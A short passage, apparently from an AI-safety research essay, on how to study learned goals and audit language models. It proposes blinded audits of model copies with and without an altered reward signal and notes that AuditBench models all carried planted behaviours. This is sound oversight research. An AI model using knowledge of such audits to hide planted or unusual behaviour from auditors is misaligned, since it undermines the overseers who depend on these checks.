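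Such comparisons are easier to run with small agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 ways of training agents on one or more tasks in sequence and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. A study like this can relate the goals agents learn to how they were trained, and it includes the agents that turned out well.

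Developers could run a similar test on moderately sized language models. They could train several copies from the same starting point, change one reward signal in half of them, and ask auditors who do not know which copies were changed to list the unusual traits of each. The unchanged copies would show how often auditors report traits unrelated to the change. *AuditBench* could not measure this because every model in it had a planted behaviour.
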